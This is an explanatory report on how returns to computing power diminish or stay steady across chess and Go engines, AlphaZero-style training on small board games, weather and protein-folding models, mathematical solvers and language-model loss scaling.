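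This can be checked for newer programs, because the later tests measured the gain from each doubling directly. The gain would be constant if returns were logarithmic, or if they followed a power law, in which each doubling multiplies playing strength by the same factor. But Houdini's gain fell by three-quarters over twelve doublings, and the error in the last measurement is only about six points. Gwern may well be right about Belle, however, since matches of twenty games are too short to establish the shape of a curve.

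Gwern is also right that chess programs have not reached a plateau. Laskos estimated that Houdini would still gain 25 points per doubling when given a week to play every 40 moves.

### How much of the decline comes from the scoring

One of the wiki's more recent tests helps separate the effect of draws from the quality of play. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14, which had one to eight times as much time. Each match had about 36,000 pairs of games, and the engines swapped colours within each pair. The testers used both balanced openings and unbalanced ones, which give one side a clear advantage and so produce fewer draws.

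*Useful data* also scores the matches by a measure that leaves out tied pairs. This measure is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with a 2–0 result counting double. Its units differ from Elo points, so only the changes within each column of the table are comparable. Both columns show Stockfish 14's average gain per doubling over the three doublings.

| Stockfish 17's time | Openings | Gain in Elo points | Gain on the pair measure |
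|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | balanced | 41 | 64 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | unbalanced | 39 | 57 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | balanced | 21 | 52 |

In the slower games, the same extra computing power added either 39 or 21 Elo points, depending only on the openings. The Elo gain was smaller in the slower games than in the faster ones, by about half with balanced openings and about a third with unbalanced ones. On the pair measure, the gain fell by less than a fifth with either kind of opening.

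Over this range, most of the decline comes from draws and the way Elo ratings count them. A program that needs to win from the normal starting position can't avoid draws, but they hide improvements in play that still show up in games from unbalanced openings. The shrinking Elo gain therefore overstates how quickly extra search stops being useful. The smaller decline on the pair measure is better evidence that improvements get harder to find. That measure covers only a sixfold change in time, so it can't show whether the decline speeds up in much longer searches, as Komodo's falling ratio of wins to losses suggests it might.

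## Go, Hex and other board games: search compute and training compute

Go provides a check on the chess results because its games almost never end in a draw, so if the gain per doubling shrinks in Go too, draws are not the reason. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, or 9 by 9 in a smaller version, and the player who controls more of the board wins. White moves second and receives extra points, known as komi, as compensation. Komi usually includes half a point, so the scores can't be tied.

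Go also posed problems that chess programs' methods couldn't solve. The first player has 361 possible moves on the large board, compared with 20 in chess, so doubling a program's speed adds less search depth. Counting stones is a poor guide to who is ahead, which left programs without a good way to score a position.

### Monte Carlo tree search

From 2006 onwards, Go programs improved rapidly using Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no scoring rule. It estimates the value of a move by playing many games from it to the end, largely at random, and counting the wins. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) describes a basic version that repeats three steps until time runs out.

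1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree of positions it has already stored. At each position it picks the move with the highest score on the formula below.
2. When it reaches a position it has not visited before, it plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves. This is a playout.
3. It adds the result, a win or a loss, to the record of every position along the path.

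The program then plays the move it has tried most often. The formula in the first step is

score of a move = wins / tries + √(2 ln(total tries) / tries)

where "total tries" covers all the moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly explored. Suppose it has made 100 tries from a position. One move has won 36 times out of 60 and another 4 times out of 10. The first scores 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99 and the second 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the program tries the second move again despite its worse record. If that move keeps losing, its score drops and the search goes back to the first.

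The tree therefore grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. Doubling the computing power doubles the number of playouts per move, which makes the tree larger and the win counts more reliable.

Strong programs use playouts that are only partly random. *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) describes a program whose playouts usually capture threatened stones and favor moves that match common local patterns. Switching off the capturing rule lowered Pachi's rating by 563 Elo points in a test with about 5,000 playouts per move and by 949 points in a test with 250,000. The two tests used different opponents, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that good playouts become more valuable as computing power grows.

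### What doubling the playouts adds

Grace reports that in 2008 Don Dailey tested how much extra playouts helped two programs on the 9×9 board: MoGo, one of the best of the time, and the much weaker FatMan. He started MoGo at 64 playouts per move and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equally strong, then repeatedly doubled both numbers. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher numbers of playouts. A 100-point advantage means an expected score of 64% against the same program with half the computing power.

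The first few doublings added far more. Weston (2008) quotes a test in which Dailey rated MoGo's three lowest levels by their games against GNU Go, an older type of program. The ratings were 1003, 1202 and 1507, but the lowest is very uncertain because the weakest version won only 1% of its games. Over MoGo's first nine doublings, the average gain was about 198 points in the main study and 146 against GNU Go.

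Bourki and colleagues, who worked on MoGo, had the program play copies of itself that used half as many playouts. The gains in the table are calculated from the scores in those games using the Elo formula.

| Playouts per move | Score, 9×9 | Gain, 9×9 | Score, 19×19 | Gain, 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
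| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the large board, the gain fell by about 85% over eight doublings. The last figure has an error of about 12 points, so chance can't explain the fall. The gain also shrank in Havannah, a game of connecting stones on a hexagonal grid. With the better of two kinds of playout, the side with twice as many playouts scored 63% at 100 playouts per move and 52% at 10,000.

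Baudiš and Gailly tested Pachi on the large board against another program, Fuego. Fuego always had 550,000 playouts per move, while Pachi's rose from 15,625 to 8 million in nine doublings. Pachi gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources. At the top of the range, where Pachi took up to two minutes per move, it gained about 50. Baudiš and Gailly saw no sign of a plateau.

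Fuego received a head start of either 22.5 or 50.5 points to keep these games close. The curves for the two head starts had much the same shape. If the gain had shrunk only because Pachi was already winning nearly every game, the larger head start should have delayed the decline.

The measured gain depended heavily on the opponent. Going from one processor core to two raised Pachi's rating by 380 points when it played copies of itself, but by only 150 against another program. Going from 2 machines to 128 added 340 points in self-play and 200 against Fuego, or 57 and 33 points per doubling. In Osterlund's chess tests, self-play raised the gain only from about 140 points to 160. MoGo's results in the table come from self-play, so they probably overstate what it would have gained against other opponents.

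### Why the gain shrinks in Go

Go programs were still far from perfect play on the large board, so near-perfect play doesn't explain the decline there any better than draws do. In the forum discussion *Go questions*, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, noted that the top programs needed a handicap of about five stones against professionals, a gap he put at more than 1,000 Elo points. He guessed that returns diminish even faster against humans than against other programs, though he had little data.

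Bourki and colleagues blame the playouts. If nearly random play gives the wrong value for a position, more playouts only estimate that wrong value more precisely. Their example is a capturing race, in which two groups of stones surround each other and each side tries to capture first. Even a beginner can see that Black has already won this race and should play elsewhere. MoGo found a good move every time with 1,000 playouts, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. They also tried adding a module that solves capturing races, but no version with the module did better than 54% in this position at 30,000 playouts.

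Other programs had similar trouble. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree* tested ten leading programs in 2012 and 2013 on positions with two separate fights, or with groups that neither side can safely capture. The playouts of a few of the best programs seemed to judge most of these positions correctly. When a program's playouts got a position wrong, searching the whole board rarely corrected the error. This supports the explanation of Bourki and colleagues, since better playouts solved problems that extra search usually did not.

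The decline in Go is therefore a stronger case of diminishing returns than the one in chess, where much of the fall comes from draws. But it applies to one kind of program, and later programs replaced the playouts with neural networks trained to judge positions. Laskos's *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines* reports matches between a version of Crazy Stone with such a network and copies of itself that had half as much time. The version with more time won 58 games out of 80 on a phone and 56 out of 80 on a computer ten to twelve times as fast. These scores imply gains of 168 and 147 points, but each has an error of more than 40 points, which is too large to tell from this test whether the gain shrinks as the hardware gets faster. Laskos adds that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, also benefited from more hardware.

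### How AlphaZero learns

All of these tests changed only the amount of search, not the program's knowledge. Training compute changes that knowledge, and the best evidence on its effects in games comes from small versions of AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. One is an estimate, v, of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The other is a probability, p, for each legal move. The search uses v in place of playouts and p to decide which moves deserve attention first. According to Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, it follows the move with the highest value of

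Q + c · p · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here Q is the average of v over the positions the search has reached through the move, and the constant c controls how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so in a long search the choice depends mainly on Q.

Training starts from a network with random weights and needs no human games. The program plays against itself and runs a search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can learn from its results. Training adjusts p towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and v towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, which gives it better results to learn from.

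This is a limited form of self-improvement. Each version of the player produces the training data for the next, but the training method never changes. Even with this feedback, playing strength has risen very regularly with computing power.

### Hex on boards of different sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A game can't end in a draw. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because its rules are simple and its board size is easy to change.

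Jones trained about 200 networks for boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved each network at many points during training, which gave him 2,800 players. Each pair of players for the same board size then played 1,024 games. An existing Hex program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and give weaker players negative ratings.

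For each amount of training compute, he then took the best rating that any player had reached. He called the resulting curve the compute frontier. It starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and becomes flat again at perfect play. The fitted line for the rising part is

R = 510 · log₁₀(training compute) − 430 · (board size) − 4,400

with compute measured in arithmetic operations. On a 9×9 board, the line reaches perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Each extra row and column raises the compute needed for perfect play by a factor of seven. The rising part covers about 1,860 points on the 9×9 board, so the gain stayed roughly constant for some twelve doublings. Houdini's chess gain fell by three-quarters over the same number of doublings of search.

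Jones rounds the slope to 500 points for each factor of ten, which is 150 points per doubling. A player with twice its opponent's training compute should therefore score about 70%. Jones says two-thirds, which would correspond to only 120 points. As a check, he rated all the players by their games against a single top player. This gave a slope of 600 points for each factor of ten, but the results were noisier.

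The formula uses the same slope for every board size, so the constancy across sizes is partly an assumption. Some independent support comes from Jones's predictions of the frontier on larger boards, which he made by fitting the formula to smaller boards alone. The predictions were accurate and improved rapidly as he included more board sizes, which would be surprising if the true slopes differed much.

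The straight line also depends on choosing the right network size for each compute budget. A single network improved quickly and then levelled off, and moving further along the frontier took a larger network as well as more training. A flattening curve for one training run is therefore weak evidence that more computing power would no longer improve play.

Jones had wondered whether performance would suddenly jump at some amount of compute, which might have meant the network had discovered a key idea. He found no such jumps in Hex, though he thought this might be because the game's rules are simple.

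#### A game of random numbers

Jones compares the results with a simple model that he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one side draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first side wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each player's pool of strategies growing in proportion to its compute and the player with the best strategy winning.

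In this model, playing strength is proportional to compute. Doubling compute doubles the odds of winning, whatever the starting level, which is a constant gain of 120 points per doubling. The model can therefore explain a steady gain without referring to search depth. But it matches Hex only roughly, since the gain there is 150 points per doubling, which gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Results from other games make the resemblance look more like a coincidence.

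### Exchanging training for search

All the players on the frontier used the same amount of search per move. Jones also varied the search, from a single position to 512 positions, for players he had trained to different levels on the 9×9 board. A player trained with ten times as much compute needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same rating.

This exchange rate, combined with the slope of 500 points per factor of ten, implies that doubling search was worth about 128 points. That is only a rough average, because as search increased, a given player's rating rose slowly at first, then faster, and then levelled off.

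The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to need far less compute than training for the same improvement in play. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. But training is done only once, while search is repeated at every move. Someone who needs a strong player for a single game may do best to use a lot of search, while someone who wants to run thousands of copies can train more and search less on every move. More training can replace search only up to a point, because a player has to search at least one position.

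A larger network needs more compute to evaluate each position, which complicates the trade-off between training compute and search compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, gave fully trained Connect Four agents the same search compute per move, so those with larger networks could examine fewer positions. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, beyond which the improvement stopped. This size tended to be larger when the agents had more search compute.

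### Connect Four and Pentago

In the main part of their 2022 study, Neumann and Gros test whether Jones's pattern holds in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board and then rotate a quarter of it, trying to line up five. A Pentago player has up to 288 options each turn, compared with at most seven in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros trained networks of different sizes on each game, with six separate runs for each size, and rated over 2,000 players in all.

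They found that ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of both network size and training compute. They express this as a power law for playing strength:

playing strength ∝ Cᵅ

where C is training compute. Since the rating is 400 times the logarithm of playing strength, doubling C always adds 400 × α × log₁₀(2), or about 120α points.

| Game | α for training compute | Points per doubling | α for network size | Points per doubling |
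|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 150 | – | – |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 66 | 0.88 | 106 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 66 | 0.87 | 105 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 45 | 0.75 | 90 |

The figures for network size apply when every network is trained enough to get close to its best performance, so they leave out the extra compute needed to train larger networks. The figures for training compute use the best network size for each amount of compute and are the ones to compare with Hex.

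Connect Four and Pentago are very different games but have almost the same exponents, and Neumann and Gros suggest that both may belong to a wider class of games that share these exponents. The exponent for Hex is more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they point out that Jones increased both the depth and the width of his Hex networks, while they increased only the width of theirs. The gain per doubling may depend on the design of the program as much as on the game.

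Neumann and Gros also derived the best network size for a given budget. Along the frontier, playing strength grows in proportion to C^0.55. For a fully trained network of size N, it grows in proportion to N^0.88. The two are consistent if

best network size ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

so doubling the compute calls for a network about one and a half times as large. The measured sizes fitted this prediction well in both games.

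#### Checking the ratings against solvers

Pachi's results show that self-play can greatly inflate a gain, so these slopes need checking against other opponents. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros used a solver, which calculates the result of perfect play from any position. Players with the largest networks came within ten points of the solver, which confirms that the ratings levelled off because there was almost nothing left to learn.

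The solver was too strong to be useful for rating the weaker players, some of which never won a game against it. Neumann and Gros therefore made a series of weaker solvers by adding different amounts of randomness to its moves. When they rated the players only by their games against this series, the exponent for network size was nearly the same as before, so the straight line is not a product of self-play, at least for Connect Four.

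For Pentago, they built an opponent from their best player by giving it ten times as much search and using a four-terabyte database to make its first moves perfect. Ratings again levelled off near this opponent's strength.

#### How far the straight line might extend

In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the gain from each doubling of training compute stayed roughly constant until the programs had almost mastered the game. MoGo's gain from doubling search compute, however, was already falling when it was far below professional level. One likely reason for the difference is that extra search can't correct mistakes in how a program judges positions, while a larger network with more training can learn to judge them better.

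But these games are small enough that Jones could train a perfect 9×9 Hex player in under three hours on one graphics card. The results don't show that the line would stay straight over the much larger range of compute between a beginner and a perfect player in Go or chess.

Neumann and Gros argue that the full-size programs could have been stronger for the same compute. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play, and AlphaZero both improved very little late in training. If the scaling law for small games also applied to these programs, their networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind spent on them, and training a larger network for fewer steps would have produced a stronger player. This is speculative, because DeepMind used a different type of network on much more complex games. Smaller networks also had a practical advantage, because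 they can examine more positions in the time allowed for a move.

### Common positions and Zipf's law

In their 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros try to explain these power laws by how often different positions occur. They start from Zipf's law, a pattern best known from language, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on.

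A game tree produces a similar pattern. If every position offers ten equally likely moves, there are ten positions after one move, each occurring in one game out of ten. After two moves there are a hundred, each occurring in one game out of a hundred. A position ranked around 100th by frequency therefore occurs in about one game out of 100. Real games are less regular, but Neumann and Gros found that frequency fell in proportion to 1/rank^α in the games of their AlphaZero players, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Games with random moves gave similar results, so the pattern comes mostly from the rules rather than the players' strategy.

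A theory developed for language models connects this to the effect of network size. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with the most common, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A network twice as large then learns twice as many skills, but the additional ones contribute less because they are rarer. If the frequencies of the skills follow Zipf's law, the remaining error falls as a power of network size.

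The Connect Four networks partly fit this account. They judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the most common positions come early in the game and take a solver the longest to work out. If difficulty alone determined accuracy, the pattern would be reversed. But accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory implies a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned skills.

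In another test, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the trained players chose their moves. With less randomness, the same games came up more often and the Zipf curve became steeper. The exponent for network size also changed, even in a range where the players' chance of choosing a perfect move stayed the same. This is reasonable evidence that the frequency of positions affects the measured exponent.

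However, the theory does not yet explain the size of the gain. In the theory's simplest form, error falls in proportion to 1/N^(α−1), which requires α to be greater than 1. With the values of α measured in games, larger networks would not steadily reduce error. Another problem is that the theory predicts error, while Elo ratings depend on who wins. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they do not have a full explanation.

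Error and rating can give very different impressions of how much networks improve with size. In the 2022 study, larger networks were hardly better at estimating who would win from Connect Four positions produced by random moves, even though ratings rose steadily. In the 2024 study, which used positions from the players' own games, larger networks were clearly more accurate. Random moves lead to many positions that good players never reach, so a test on those positions can miss most of the improvement.

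### When larger networks play worse

In checkers and Oware (a game of moving and capturing seeds), ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros trained other Oware programs with different settings that reached higher ratings, so the peak was not a ceiling.

They again attribute this to common positions. Connect Four and Pentago boards fill up during the game, so late positions are extremely varied and each one is rare. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board, and many games end in one of a small number of nearly empty positions. For instance, two kings on a checkers board can stand in only 992 arrangements. These endings are among the most common positions in the training data, although they are easy to play with a little search.

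The larger Oware networks judged endings better than the smaller ones did, but they judged openings worse. During training, the largest network's errors on opening positions fell and then rose again. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets what it learned about openings, but not endings, because the value of an opening position keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of a nearly finished game stays fixed.

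They present this mechanism as a hypothesis. Removing all the late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, which counts against a simple version of it. In 2022 they had instead suspected the format in which Oware positions enter the network. In a separate test task with similar symptoms, large networks trained normally once each new version had to beat the current one before it could produce training data. The problem may therefore lie in the training method, in which case a better method could remove it.

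The failure also makes it hard to estimate how much Oware players gain from training compute. The compute frontier includes only the best player for each budget, so the failed networks don't appear on it. The frontier rose in a straight line over several orders of magnitude of compute, at about 45 points per doubling, but Neumann and Gros caution that the poor results of the largest networks make this slope unreliable. The gain of 90 points per doubling of network size is also uncertain, and probably too low, because the Oware networks had too little training to get close to their best and the gain was still growing when training stopped.

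## Weather forecasting, protein folding and mathematical solvers

Steady gains from computing power might occur only in games, because games have fixed rules and a clear winner. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They reconstructed how much computing power each field had used over the years and compared it with a measure of performance.

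The records varied widely in quality. The chess ratings and search speeds came from tournament reports, books and old newspapers, and covered programs from 1957 to 2019. The Go data started with a database of games between programs and humans, and developers were asked to fill the gaps. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had figures for its supercomputers since the 1950s and for the errors in its temperature forecasts since the 1970s. The oil data covered BP's supercomputers and the success rate of its exploratory offshore wells, which were compared with each other.

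Protein folding was the hardest case. The task is to predict the three-dimensional shape that a chain of amino acids folds into. A regular competition called CASP scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how closely they match the shape measured in a laboratory. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the competition and could work out the computing power used by only five programs.

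In each field they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computing power:

performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase, and multiplying it by 0.30 gives the gain per doubling.

| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 | 73 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 | 74 | 49% |
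| Weather, 3 days ahead | temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 0.10 °F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | CASP score | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% |

The last column is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. Thompson and colleagues treat it as the contribution of computing power, and in chess they attribute the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. This overstates the contribution of computing power, because the line mixes the effects of faster machines and better programs, as Felten's graph of chess ratings did. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

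The data also don't establish that returns are logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which did about as well in most fields. For three-day weather forecasts, the power law accounts for 92% of the variation, compared with 94% for the logarithmic fit. The two differ mainly in what they predict beyond the data. The average error was 3.0 °F in 2017. Nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring it to zero under the logarithmic fit, but only to about 1.4 °F under the power law. Zero error is implausible because tiny inaccuracies in the measured starting conditions can grow into large differences later, so the logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely.

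### How much of the gain computing power caused

Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have tested the effect directly. NOAA, for example, can run a calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether a machine twice as fast would improve its forecasts. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gains in the table.

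As a further check, they compared changes in performance with changes in computing power between successive observations. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power was 209 points, close to the original estimate. In chess, it fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, so the remaining gain could be due to chance. In weather forecasting, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear relationship with computing power. This check may understate the gains, since programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware, but it leaves their size in doubt.

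The estimate for oil is especially fragile. BP's computing power grew about 160,000-fold. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that implies a rise of more than 220 points in the success rate, which can't exceed 100%. The estimate is so high because Thompson and colleagues first adjusted for a decline of 14 points a year, which they attributed to the easiest sites running out. A modest error in that trend would change the result considerably. The researchers had also planned to study Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total, but dropped all three because the data were too sparse or looked wrong.

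An experiment with a single program allows a better test for protein folding. The Rosetta@home project, which runs on tens of thousands of computers worldwide, generated more candidate structures for each protein and recorded how the scores changed. Thompson and colleagues write that each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance on the hardest proteins by 3%, but their results table lists a gain equivalent to 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. The table's other statistics fit the smaller figure.

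The five programs in their main analysis, which covers the same kind of protein, differ in computing power by a factor of about 100,000. On their fitted line, that increase corresponds to a gain of 33 points. At Rosetta's rate, it would add 1.5 points, or 15 if the larger figure is right, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods. Two of the five programs are versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which uses a neural network to learn from known protein structures. AlphaFold needed a great deal of computing power, but running an older method for longer would not have produced the same result.

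Thompson and colleagues suspect that the pattern extends well beyond their five fields, because many others also rely on finer approximations and deeper searches. However, people in all five fields measure performance with a numerical score and have kept buying larger computers. If extra computing power made no difference in a field, people there would have had little reason to keep buying it, and the field would be unlikely to appear in such a study.

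### Why finer weather forecasts cost so much

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions in each cell will change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. Smaller cells represent mountains and storms more accurately.

Halving the width of the cells doubles their number from east to west and again from north to south, so there are four times as many. The time step must also shrink. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, a 2024 paper that derives the cost of finer grids, gives the reason: information must not travel through two cells in one step. With cells half as wide, the model has to take twice as many steps, which brings the total to eight times the work:

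cost ∝ 1 / (grid spacing)³

*The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part II* (2024) compares a 25 km grid and a 600-second time step with a 12.5 km grid and a 300-second time step. The finer version should take eight times as long to run on the same computers, because it has four times as many grid columns and twice as many time steps. Measurements in *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) roughly confirm this scaling down to a grid spacing of 1.3 km. Doubling the number of vertical layers as well would raise the factor from eight to about sixteen.

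The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) refined its grid from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. That is about four and a half halvings, which by this rule took about 13,000 times as much computing power. Even finer grids need far more. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports that a model called SCREAM, running at 3.3 km, needed 8,192 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer to simulate 419.5 days of weather per day.

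Each doubling of computing power thus narrows the cells by about 21%, whatever their current width. As with search depth in chess, this arithmetic does not show how much accuracy the extra detail adds. The slope that Thompson and colleagues found corresponds to a gain in accuracy of about 0.3 °F each time the cell width halves, but forecasts also improved for other reasons. Forecasters began running the same model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions, and satellites gave them better measurements to start from.

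### Forecasts from learned models

Since 2025, weather services have also used models that learn from past weather instead of calculating the physics. ECMWF has run one, AIFS, in regular operation since February 2025. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables several days ahead. heise online's *European Weather Service* reports that an AIFS forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one.

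This departs greatly from the old relation. On the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, cutting a 3.0 °F error by 5 to 15% would take roughly 3 to 23 times as much computing power. The new method improved accuracy while using far less computing power per forecast. The comparison is loose, because the fitted line describes American temperature forecasts and ECMWF's figures cover many variables.

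NOAA introduced its own learned model in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), it uses 0.3% of the computing resources that NOAA's physics model needs. In early tests, a system that combined learned and physics-based forecasts did better than either kind alone.

These savings exclude training, as TechSpot points out in its report on NOAA's models, and they also exclude producing the training data. Most learned models rely on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics model. ECMWF slides from February 2026 put the one-off cost of ERA5 at about 83,000 times that of one high-resolution physics forecast. Even the version of the AIFS ensemble introduced in May 2026 takes its starting conditions from the physics system. The learned models need little computing power to run partly because decades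 of earlier computation went into their training data.

Learned weather models also have diminishing returns. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models of many sizes trained on the ERA5 weather dataset, error fell predictably over a thousandfold range of training compute. One of these models matched GraphCast, a leading learned model, with less than a tenth of the training compute that the paper estimates for GraphCast. But two larger models, trained with 5 and 37.5 times the largest compute budget in that range, were both less accurate than the trend predicted.

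The likely cause is a shortage of data. The two larger models had to reuse the same weather records about 6 and 14 times, and they began to fit those records more closely than new weather. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in data cut the error measure of one model, Aurora, by a factor of up to 3.2. But the historical record grows only as time passes, however fast computers become. Changing the method produced a large immediate gain but left forecasters with a different bottleneck.

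### Solvers, where the output is time or problem size

For many mathematical problems, an answer is either right or wrong, so progress means solving the same problem faster or solving a larger one in the same time. These two measures give very different estimates of progress.

In Boolean satisfiability, the returns to computing power depend on whether they are measured by problem size or solving time. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each doubling of computing power lets a program that checks them all handle only one more variable in a given time. The size of the formulas it can handle therefore grows logarithmically with computing power. Each doubling also halves the time needed to check any given formula, so returns measured by time do not diminish.

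Practical solvers avoid most of this checking. Grace measured how quickly they improved, using results from competitions held in 2007, 2009 and 2011. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems, the best time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year, on similar hardware. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second. Grace infers that progress on any one problem should slow as that problem becomes easier to solve.

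Solving times for individual problems sometimes fell far more abruptly. In results from the researcher João Marques-Silva, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, while another still could not be solved within 3,000 seconds in 2001. He chose these problems to illustrate rapid progress, so they are not typical, and it is unclear how much the hardware changed.

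Integer programming has one of the fastest records of improvement. It means finding the best whole-number values, such as how many aircraft to assign to each route, under a set of constraints. Grace reports a test of successive versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 practical problems. Speed roughly doubled each year, and the details suggest that the hardware was the same throughout. Sixteen doublings make a program about 65,000 times as fast. Yet if every additional variable doubled the time a problem took, that speedup would allow only 16 more variables in the same time.

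Grace warns that integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much, which makes it a poor guide to algorithms in general. Progress can also stall. Better algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speed-up in linear programming, a related type of problem, before 2004 but added little between 2004 and 2011.

Better methods for factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, changed how much each doubling of computing power adds. The simplest method tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root, so each additional digit multiplies the work by about 3.2, and doubling the computing power adds only 0.6 of a digit. Grace found that the record rose by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, to 222 digits, while the computing time used for each record grew about ten-thousandfold. That is roughly 8 digits per doubling, though the average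 includes the effect of improved methods.

The right measure depends on the question. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, Grace suggests measuring output in the same units as input. If the input is computing power, an AI system that makes its own software twice as fast has gained the equivalent of one doubling, even if the largest problem it can solve has barely grown.

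## Language models: loss, test scores and length of tasks

How much language models gain from more computing power also depends on the measure. As developers increase training compute, models' error in predicting text falls in small, steady steps. Scores on a single test can rise from near zero to near perfect within a few years, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every few months. Simple formulas connect these measures.

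### Prediction loss

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and in 2022 fitted the formula

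loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training text grow.

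Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Doubling the compute is therefore enough for about 41% more parameters and 41% more text. The table applies this to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.247 | 1.937 |
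| 2 times as much | 0.222 | 1.912 |
| 10 times as much | 0.175 | 1.865 |
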